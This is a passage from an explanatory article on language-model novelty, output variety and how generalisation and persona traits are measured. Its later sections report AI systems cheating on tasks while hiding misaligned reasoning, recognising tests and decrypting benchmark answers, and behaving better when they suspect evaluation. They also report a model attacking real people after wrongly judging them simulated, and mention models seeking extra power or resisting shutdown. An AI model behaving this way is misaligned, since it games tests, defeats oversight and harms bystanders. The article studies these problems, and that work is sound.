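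The models' more unusual expressions were also less likely to fit their context. In text by OLMo 2, the larger model, each standard deviation of extra novelty cut the odds that an expression fitted by about 38%, while novelty made no measurable difference in the human stories. Saakyan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, and the odds of an expression being creative were about half as high for these models as for the human writers. One writer marked GPT-5's description of a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs" as not fitting the passage. Each of these two models wrote only five passages, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger, and newer models may do better.

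### Searching for the same meaning

A paraphrase can have new n-grams without any new content. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore searched for similar meanings. They used an embedding function φ, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings become lists that point in similar directions. The novelty of an output y is its distance from the closest passage d in the training data:

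novelty(y) = min over d of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))].

A copy scores 0, and a text whose closest match has a cosine similarity of 0.7 scores 0.3.

The method first retrieves the 100 training passages most similar to the whole output. A more precise model then compares pieces of the output, from 50 to 500 tokens long, with those passages. Finally, the method divides each similarity by the median similarity for human text that was not in the training data. If a piece has a similarity of 0.6 and the human median is 0.5, its calibrated similarity is 1.2, so it is closer to the training data than typical human writing is.

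Davydov and colleagues applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public pretraining data. When the models continued a 1,000-token extract from a human document, SmolLM's text was about as novel as human text and SmolLM2's was slightly less novel. Without an extract, both families produced text closer to the training data, especially in short pieces. A prompt therefore seems to move a model away from the most common content of its training data.

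Nonsense easily counts as novel, so the researchers also examined tasks where they could discard bad answers. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems were close to the training data, as expected, since there are few sensible ways to explain a sum. Correct answers to questions about common misconceptions were further from it. In most comparisons, the instruction-tuned models' answers were more novel than the base models', most clearly for SmolLM2. Davydov and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning teaches a model to compose answers in new ways.

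That conclusion is less certain than the measurement. The search covered the pretraining data but not the instruction-tuning data, so an answer copied from a tuning example would count as novel. The comparison also used each model's correct answers, so it covered different sets of problems before and after tuning. The larger SmolLM2 model solved 394 mathematics problems before tuning and 649 afterwards, and the additional problems may have had fewer close matches in the pretraining data.

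Filtering for correctness evidently did not remove every answer that was novel because it was worse. In one example, the models were asked what happens if you swallow gum. The base model answered that it is not harmful, with a calibrated similarity of 4.88, while the instruction-tuned model warned that gum can block the digestive system, with a similarity of 0.51. The test counted both answers as correct, but its reference answer was that the gum passes through, so the instruction-tuned model's answer was both more novel and more misleading.

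### Tracing an answer to its sources

A similar passage in the training data may have had no effect on an answer, and a passage with a large effect may look quite different from it. Influence functions estimate the effect directly. They address the question of how an answer's probability would change if training had included one more copy of a document z. For a model near the minimum of its total training loss,

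influence(z) ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z).

The two gradients, marked ∇, measure how each log probability changes with the parameters. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the training loss curves, and so how much changing the parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the data.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the curvature is 100, and raising the parameter by one unit would raise log p(z) by 3 and log p(answer) by 2. An extra copy of z moves the parameter by 3/100 = 0.03, which raises log p(answer) by 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 and makes the answer about 6% more probable. A document that pushed the parameter the other way would make the answer less probable.

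H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated it for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence was spread over many documents, which suggests that the models' typical answers did not come from a few memorised passages. In smaller models, the most influential documents often only shared words with the answer. For an answer in which an assistant said it would prefer not to be shut down, the most influential documents for the smallest model included irrelevant texts with similar phrases, while those for the largest model were about survival and AI characters with emotions.

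Although the models generalised well across wording and subject, Grosse and colleagues found that they depended closely on the order of phrases. A document that mentioned the first US president and then George Washington could influence an answer that mentioned them in the same order, but its influence nearly vanished when the researchers reversed the order.

In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues asked whether models answer reasoning problems the same way they recall facts. They estimated the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each factual answer depended on its own set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For simple mathematics, a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type that had different numbers. To find the slope of a line, for example, the models drew on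 documents that explained the method in words or code but rarely contained the answer.

This is good evidence that the models had learned procedures, at least for simple problems. But the 5 million documents were a small sample of the pretraining data, so the same problems could have been elsewhere in it. Another limitation is that influence functions estimate the effect of a small change to a trained model, so they can't establish what the model would have learned if a whole kind of document had been missing from the start.

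Newer work distinguishes training text that matches a model's output from training text that influenced it. OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool built on infini-gram, shows users which phrases in an OLMo model's answer occur word for word in its training data. Also in 2025, Tyler Chang and colleagues traced facts through all 160 billion tokens used to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model. Their influence method was better than ordinary keyword search at finding documents that changed the model's prediction, but worse at finding documents that stated the fact. Some of the influential documents only taught the model which names or kinds of answer are common. The two methods' results became more similar as models grew and trained on more data.

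### An answer to an open question

None of these methods can show that an idea is new to the world, because a model's training data leaves out much of what people know. The clearest evidence comes from answers to open questions, such as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem that gives a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2^n steps. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explains that the hypothesis, which dates from 1999, set a limit on any improvement: for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's algorithm needs about

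2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

steps, multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, it is 0.75 for 2^64 variables and still 0.31 for 2^1024.

Anthropic's model found its own algorithm on October 16, before OpenAI published. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model wrote 14 million tokens and had no human input while finding the core algorithm. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Both companies' proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The listing for Anthropic's paper describes the text as primarily AI-generated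 and partly understood by people.

Neither model can have copied the refutation from its training data, because the question was open. The result is therefore historically creative if it is also surprising and valuable. It was surprising, since many researchers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. Its value is theoretical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the best version of OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, expects such algorithms will never beat the standard practical method for these problems.

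### Whether the methods were new

A new result can come from old methods, and most of the evidence on how new these methods were is indirect. The 92 references in Anthropic's paper include work on satisfiability, tensors (arrays of numbers in several dimensions) and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system from the 19th century. This mixture would be consistent with a proof that combines tools from distant fields, but a reference list doesn't show which tools the algorithm needs.

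The follow-up work also suggests that the proof did not depend on a large new theory. Within days, two researchers posted simpler versions. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas of their constructions were their own, but ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches. A short proof written afterwards is limited evidence of how hard the discovery was, because an argument is much easier to simplify once someone knows that the result is true.

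Experts have commented more directly on other AI proofs from the same period. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game at once falls at least polynomially as the number of copies grows, but he left open whether it falls exponentially. OpenAI's system proved that it does. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the proof starts where his earlier paper stopped and overcomes its limitations with techniques "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in two other areas of mathematics. In Boden's terms, this is combining, because the proof drew on knowledge that was spread over several communities and that apparently nobody had put together for this problem.

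A proof that recombines known mathematics can still be important. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that was already known. If using known mathematics disqualified a proof from being new, almost no human mathematician would have produced a new one.

A stricter requirement would be transforming, where the solution needs a kind of technique that does not yet exist. Fortnow believes that the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, needs such techniques and that AI won't find them on its own. But he no longer tries to predict what AI will prove next, because in 2022 he did not imagine that AI models would be finding proofs themselves within five years. The refutation overturned an assumption behind many other results, which is a transformation of sorts.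 But Boden's term refers to changing the rules by which people generate ideas, and neither the simpler proofs nor the reference list shows that this happened.

### A research system and a chat reply

These proofs show what a language model can do under conditions very different from an ordinary chat. If a typical reply has 500 tokens, the 14 million tokens behind Anthropic's algorithm would fill 28,000 replies. The model was also an internal research model, not the public assistant.

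The published successes also come from a much larger number of attempts. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received, so it must have tried more than 3,700. OpenAI said that ten earlier proofs cost less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

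Repeated attempts are useful in mathematics because a proof checker such as Lean can pick out the successes. If a model solved a type of problem once in 200 attempts, a laboratory with a checker would eventually get a proof, while a chat user would almost always get a failed attempt, quite possibly a convincing one. Most requests for something new, such as an original and moving wedding speech, have no such checker.

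### Variety

A model can give a sensible answer to each new request and still give nearly the same answer to everyone who makes it. Users should want this when only one answer is right. For example, every beekeeper whose hives gave 10, 12 and 50 kg should get a mean of 24 kg. It is a weakness when the request is for a story, a name or a plan, because users who want to choose among different ideas get variations on the same idea.

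NoveltyBench, a 2025 test by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, measures how varied a model's answers are when it is given the same prompt ten times, using prompts that have many good answers. A classifier trained on human judgements puts two answers in the same group if a person who had seen one would gain little from the other, so more groups mean more variety. All 20 models tested produced less variety than human writers, and larger models often produced less than smaller ones from the same family. Showing a model its previous answers and asking for a different one increased variety.

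Switching to a different company's model may add less variety than one would expect. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and compared the answers of many models. Each model repeated itself, and different models produced similar ideas. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most fell into two clusters, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. This may be because the models trained on similar web text, on one another's outputs or on similar human preferences, but the comparison does not separate these causes.

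There is better evidence that post-training is one of the causes. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models at different stages of post-training. Models handled requests unlike their training examples better after reinforcement learning from human feedback than after supervised tuning, but their answers to any one request were much more alike. The fall in pass@256 after reinforcement learning on mathematics is a related loss.

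The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β), helps to explain this. In 2025, Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues argued that human raters prefer familiar text even when the answers are equally good. If so, the learned reward includes a bonus for answers that the base model already finds likely:

R(x, y) = true quality + α · log p₀(y|x).

Substituting this into the formula gives

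q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality/β).

The exponent is greater than 1, so training makes the base model's most common outputs more common and its rarest outputs rarer. Suppose the base model compares time to a river 50% of the time, to a weaver 25% of the time and to each of 25 other things 1% of the time, and that all these metaphors are equally good. With α = β, each probability is squared and rescaled. The river rises to 79%, the weaver falls to 20%, and the other 25 metaphors together fall from 25% to under 1%. If β is small, a slight preference for the familiar is enough to make the rarer metaphors nearly disappear, even if no rater dislikes them.

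This account also explains how instruction-tuned answers can be further from the pretraining data and yet more alike. Davydov and colleagues measured the distance from each answer to the nearest training passage, whereas NoveltyBench compares a model's answers with one another. Post-training could make all the answers differ from the training passages in the same way.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy needs no training. They prompt the model for several answers, with a probability for each. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, but a typical reply to a request for several contains different jokes. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct prompting.

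Other remedies change the training. Diverse preference optimisation, which Jack Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, still trains on pairs of responses, but it picks the preferred response from the good ones that are unusual and the rejected response from the poor ones that are common, so that the model no longer learns to treat familiarity as quality. DARLING, also from 2025, multiplies the reward for quality by a measure of how much a response differs in meaning from the model's other attempts, so strange but useless answers and good but repetitive ones both get a low reward. In the researchers' tests, both methods increased variety without a large loss of quality. For mathematics, the 2026 method that shifts training towards unsolved problems has a similar purpose.

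## How generalisation is tested

To show that a model handles new requests reliably, researchers need many test requests that differ from the training data in a known way, and a second model to compare with. One limerick about honey isn't enough, even if it is a new output.

### Choosing what is new

Suppose developers have 1,000 requests for verses about statistics. They want to train a model on some of them and use the rest to test whether it has learned to write such verses in general. Which requests they hold out for testing depends on what they mean by "in general".

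- Random items: They shuffle the requests and hold out 200. The test requests come from the same writers and cover the same subjects as the training requests, so only the particular items are new.
- Task families: They hold out every request for a sonnet, or every request about correlation. FLAN's developers did this with whole clusters of tasks.
- Domains: They train on requests about beekeeping and test on requests about shop sales. OpenAI did something similar when it trained a model on beneficial traits in health conversations and tested it on other subjects.
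- Later dates: They test only on requests that people wrote after the training data was complete. A later request can still repeat an old one, and it may also be easier or harder.
- Procedurally generated items: A program picks new harvests, works out the mean and median, and inserts the numbers into a template. It never runs out of items, but they all share the template.

Random splits can easily leak paraphrases of test requests into the training data. Suppose developers wrote six versions of each request, shuffled all the versions together, and put 80% into training. The chance that all five other versions of a test request stayed out of training is about 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so nearly every test request would have a paraphrase in the training data. Developers can avoid this by splitting the original requests before paraphrasing them.

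### A baseline with the same amount of training

The fairest comparison for a fine-tuned model is a copy that had the same amount of training on different material, like the baseline in OpenAI's study of beneficial traits. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5 9B on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and a second copy for just as long on correct answers to the same questions.

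The original model refused 87% of harmful requests, the copy trained on correct advice refused 79%, and the copy trained on harmful advice refused 62%. Refusals fell by 8 percentage points even when the advice was correct, which suggests that about a third of the 25-point fall after training on harmful advice would have happened whether or not the advice was harmful. Comparing the harmful-advice copy only with the original would miss this. The one-third figure is a rough estimate from only 35 requests.

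### Contamination

A held-out item isn't new to a model if the training data contains it or a close equivalent. Developers usually look for exact overlap. GPT-3's developers searched for matching runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's for matching runs of 50 characters. Neither search would match the honey problem with a question about a bakery that sold 10, 12 and 50 loaves on three days, although the calculation is the same. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that a deleted test question can also remain in discussions, fragments of solutions and synthetic data.

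In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common semantic duplicates of test items are in training data. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. OLMo 3's training data is public, so they searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for texts with embeddings similar to those of test items. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were semantic duplicates.

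Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in their CodeForces test. Several standard filters together would have removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. They also found about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in OLMo 3's reinforcement learning data. OLMo's developers have since fixed this.

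Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, then tested it on both halves. Accuracy on the half that was not duplicated rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, almost exactly as much as on the duplicated half. The model could not have been recalling answers to puzzles that were not duplicated, so it must have learned something about how to solve MuSR puzzles in general.

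The improvement on MuSR did not extend to TrueDetective, a different set of mysteries, where accuracy stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this shallow generalisation. However, random guessing would score about 24% on TrueDetective, so the model can barely do the task, which makes it a poor test of improvement. Training on texts that resembled MuSR puzzles without duplicating them hardly helped, so familiarity with the subject matter doesn't explain the gain.

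Other benchmarks gave different results. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks like broader learning. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version made the model worse.

A further experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. The researchers trained one copy of each base model on 10,000 clean examples. They trained a second copy on the same set, but with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR puzzles, four for each puzzle. The table shows the second copy's lead over the first, in percentage points, after ten passes through the data.

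| Base model | Lead on puzzles with duplicates in training | Lead on the other puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Contamination can therefore raise a score by about ten points even on items that have no duplicate in the training data. The OLMo result is the least secure, because the two copies scored the same on those items after five passes and the clean copy then got worse. The researchers also took their rate of duplication from MBPP and found no natural duplicates of MuSR in OLMo's data. Their experiment does not measure how much contamination has raised any published score.

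Outsiders can't search a model's training data for duplicates of test items if the developer keeps the data private. They can check whether the model assigns a suspiciously high probability to the exact wording of a test item, but this is unlikely to reveal an equivalent in different words. They can still measure the effect of further training by comparing two copies of the same model, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Qwen, because any duplicates in the original model's private data affect both copies equally.

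The best options for testing generalisation in a finished commercial model are new test items and a control test from the same field. If a new version gains 15 points on a famous benchmark but none on a control test that it can do reasonably well, the gain probably doesn't extend beyond the benchmark.

### Scoring a persona

The share of replies counted as showing a persona depends on the prompts and on which language model judges the replies. Researchers choose prompts unrelated to the training examples, because bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice only confirms that the training worked. The prompts should also leave the model free to show the trait or not. If a prompt requests a villain's speech, a villainous reply shows only that the model follows instructions.

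After training models on medical advice, Kaplan tested whether they would seek more resources or independence than a task needed. The test had 30 questions in six wordings each, and each model answered every wording twice because its answers vary from one run to the next. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as judge, counted a reply as aligned only if it declined the extra resources or independence.

Kaplan chose this trait because it had changed a lot in a pilot study of seven traits, then wrote new questions for the main study. Harmful training reduced aligned answers by about 18 points in the pilot and 12 in the main study. Some shrinkage in the effect is normal when researchers pick a trait for its large change, since part of that change is usually luck.

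The judge also needs testing. It agreed with reviewers on 96% of replies that took a clear position, but this is limited evidence because the sample had only 60 replies and an AI assistant was the only reviewer for 40 of them. In another check, the judge labelled all the correct medical answers safe but recognised only 77% of the harmful ones.

If the judge catches a share s of the replies that show a trait and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

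measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

and so

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

The copy of Qwen trained only on harmful advice gave harmful medical answers at a measured rate of 54% when it did not reason first. If the judge catches 77% of harmful answers (s = 0.77) and raises no false alarms (f = 0), the true rate would be about 70%. False alarms matter more for rare traits. If f is 2%, a model that never shows the trait will seem to show it in 2% of its replies. If the judge's error rates are the same for two models, the false alarms cancel out when the models are compared, but the measured difference is only (s − f) times the true one.

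Researchers often exclude incoherent replies, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did when they extracted persona vectors, because incoherent text is poor evidence of malice. If 12 of 200 replies show a trait and 40 others are incoherent, excluding the incoherent ones raises the trait's measured rate from 6% to 7.5%. Researchers should therefore report how many replies they excluded, especially if training made a model less coherent.

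A judge can also miss misbehaviour that appears only in a model's reasoning. Kaplan cites a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. In 40–80% of its misaligned responses, the model's reasoning was misaligned but its final answer was acceptable.

### How much a persona rate can vary

Suppose 12 of 200 independent replies show a trait, so the persona rate is p = 0.06. The Wilson formula gives a range of plausible true rates:

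[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With n = 200 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. If a second model showed the trait in 20 of 200 replies, its 10% rate wouldn't be enough to show that the two models really differ.

The formula assumes independent replies. If the 200 replies are ten answers to each of 20 prompts, one provocative prompt could account for most of the 12. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 200 replies count as about 54 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 2–16%. Adding new prompts is therefore usually more useful than collecting more answers to the same prompts.

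Kaplan calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, with all their wordings. Kaplan also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40–60% too small, which suggests that many researchers don't use this method.

Kaplan also compared each model's two sets of answers. Any difference had to be due to chance, and it was typically about three points on the questions about extra power. This check doesn't cover differences between training runs, which researchers can measure only by training the model again from a different random starting point.

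### Claims that a trait is absent

If none of 200 replies shows a trait, its true rate could still be above zero. At a true rate of 1.5%, the chance of no cases in 200 independent replies is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result rules out rates much above 1.5%, but a service that sends a million replies a day could still send 15,000 that show the trait. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies with no cases.

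Collecting more replies doesn't help if the test uses the wrong settings. Kaplan trained another copy of Qwen on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. When this copy reasoned before answering, it gave aligned answers to the questions about extra power only 1.2 percentage points less often than the copy trained on correct advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. Inoculated models can likewise seem harmless until a prompt resembles their training data. A report that a behaviour is absent should therefore state which prompts and settings were tested, and the highest rate of the behaviour that the test could have missed.

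### Good scores for the wrong reason

A model can do well on a test because the test resembles its training. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model further safety training on chat-style prompts. It then seemed aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Anthropic's refusal training had a similar weakness when its scenarios were close to the tests.

A model can also pass a test by using a shortcut instead of the skill that the test is meant to measure. Suppose every question in a test of statistical judgement is like the honey request, with one harvest far larger than the rest. A model that always calls the mean misleading would score 100% without doing any arithmetic. Adding a question about hives that gave 23, 24 and 25 kg would reveal the shortcut, because the mean is not misleading for those harvests.

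Other shortcuts are harder to anticipate. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. This takes considerable skill, but a different skill from the one BrowseComp is meant to test. Even a model that searches as intended may come across the answers, because some have leaked into papers and blog posts.

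### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026) on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

This makes good behaviour in that test hard to interpret, because the model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. But the figure doesn't show that its behaviour changes. A model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it, and may do so in ordinary use too. If it raised the possibility in 95% of real tasks, its suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from real use, whereas at 1% the suspicion would be reliable enough for the model to behave well only when tested.

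The figure also comes from one model in one test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that similar remarks were extremely rare in tasks that models could pass by exploiting flaws. Models may also suspect they are being tested but not write it down.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that measuring how often models suspect they are being tested doesn't show how much that suspicion matters. Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Its report gave little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

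Experiments can test how a model generalises by changing what it is told about a task while keeping the task itself the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to elicit cheating, telling models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because the testing took only a couple of days and this comparison covered a single task.

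*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. In one example it describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed more misaligned behaviour when Anthropic suppressed internal features related to fake or suspicious content.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its scores. Telling it what the test measured shifted them substantially, and a false objective shifted them in the opposite direction from the correct one. A model's guess about what a test measures may therefore affect its scores more than its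 suspicion that it is being tested.

Believing that a situation is artificial can also lead to harm. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the setting is simulated.

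Good behaviour is harder to use as evidence when a model seems to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Using real conversations can make a test harder for a model to recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes anonymised conversations with an earlier model and has the new model continue them. Outsiders seldom have such data, so OpenAI also had five of its models write new final replies to about 100,000 public conversations, and compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in real use. OpenAI cautioned that older public conversations may not bring out the same failures as current private ones.

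### What each split can support

The table assumes a fair baseline, little contamination, enough test items and no sign that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test.

| What is held out | What a good result supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | The model can handle more items from the same source | Whether it can handle requests from other sources |
| Task families | The training helps with the held-out type of task | Whether it helps with other types, and how much of the skill came from pretraining |
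| Domains | The skill or persona carries over to the tested subjects | Whether it carries over to more distant subjects |
| Later dates | The model did not memorise those exact items | Whether the items restate older ones |
| Procedurally generated items | The model can apply a procedure to new values, or to larger problems if the program makes them | Whether it can recognise when to use the procedure outside the template |

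Neither the persona rate on one held-out subject nor the probit line is enough to determine the rate on an untested subject.

Researchers can support a broader conclusion by combining splits. For the verses about statistics, they could leave limericks and beekeeping out of the fine-tuning data, then use a program to generate new sets of harvest figures, some with a misleading mean and some without. If the model did much better than an equally trained baseline, the fine-tuning would have helped with a new verse form, a new subject and new numbers together. The model could still have learned about limericks in pretraining.
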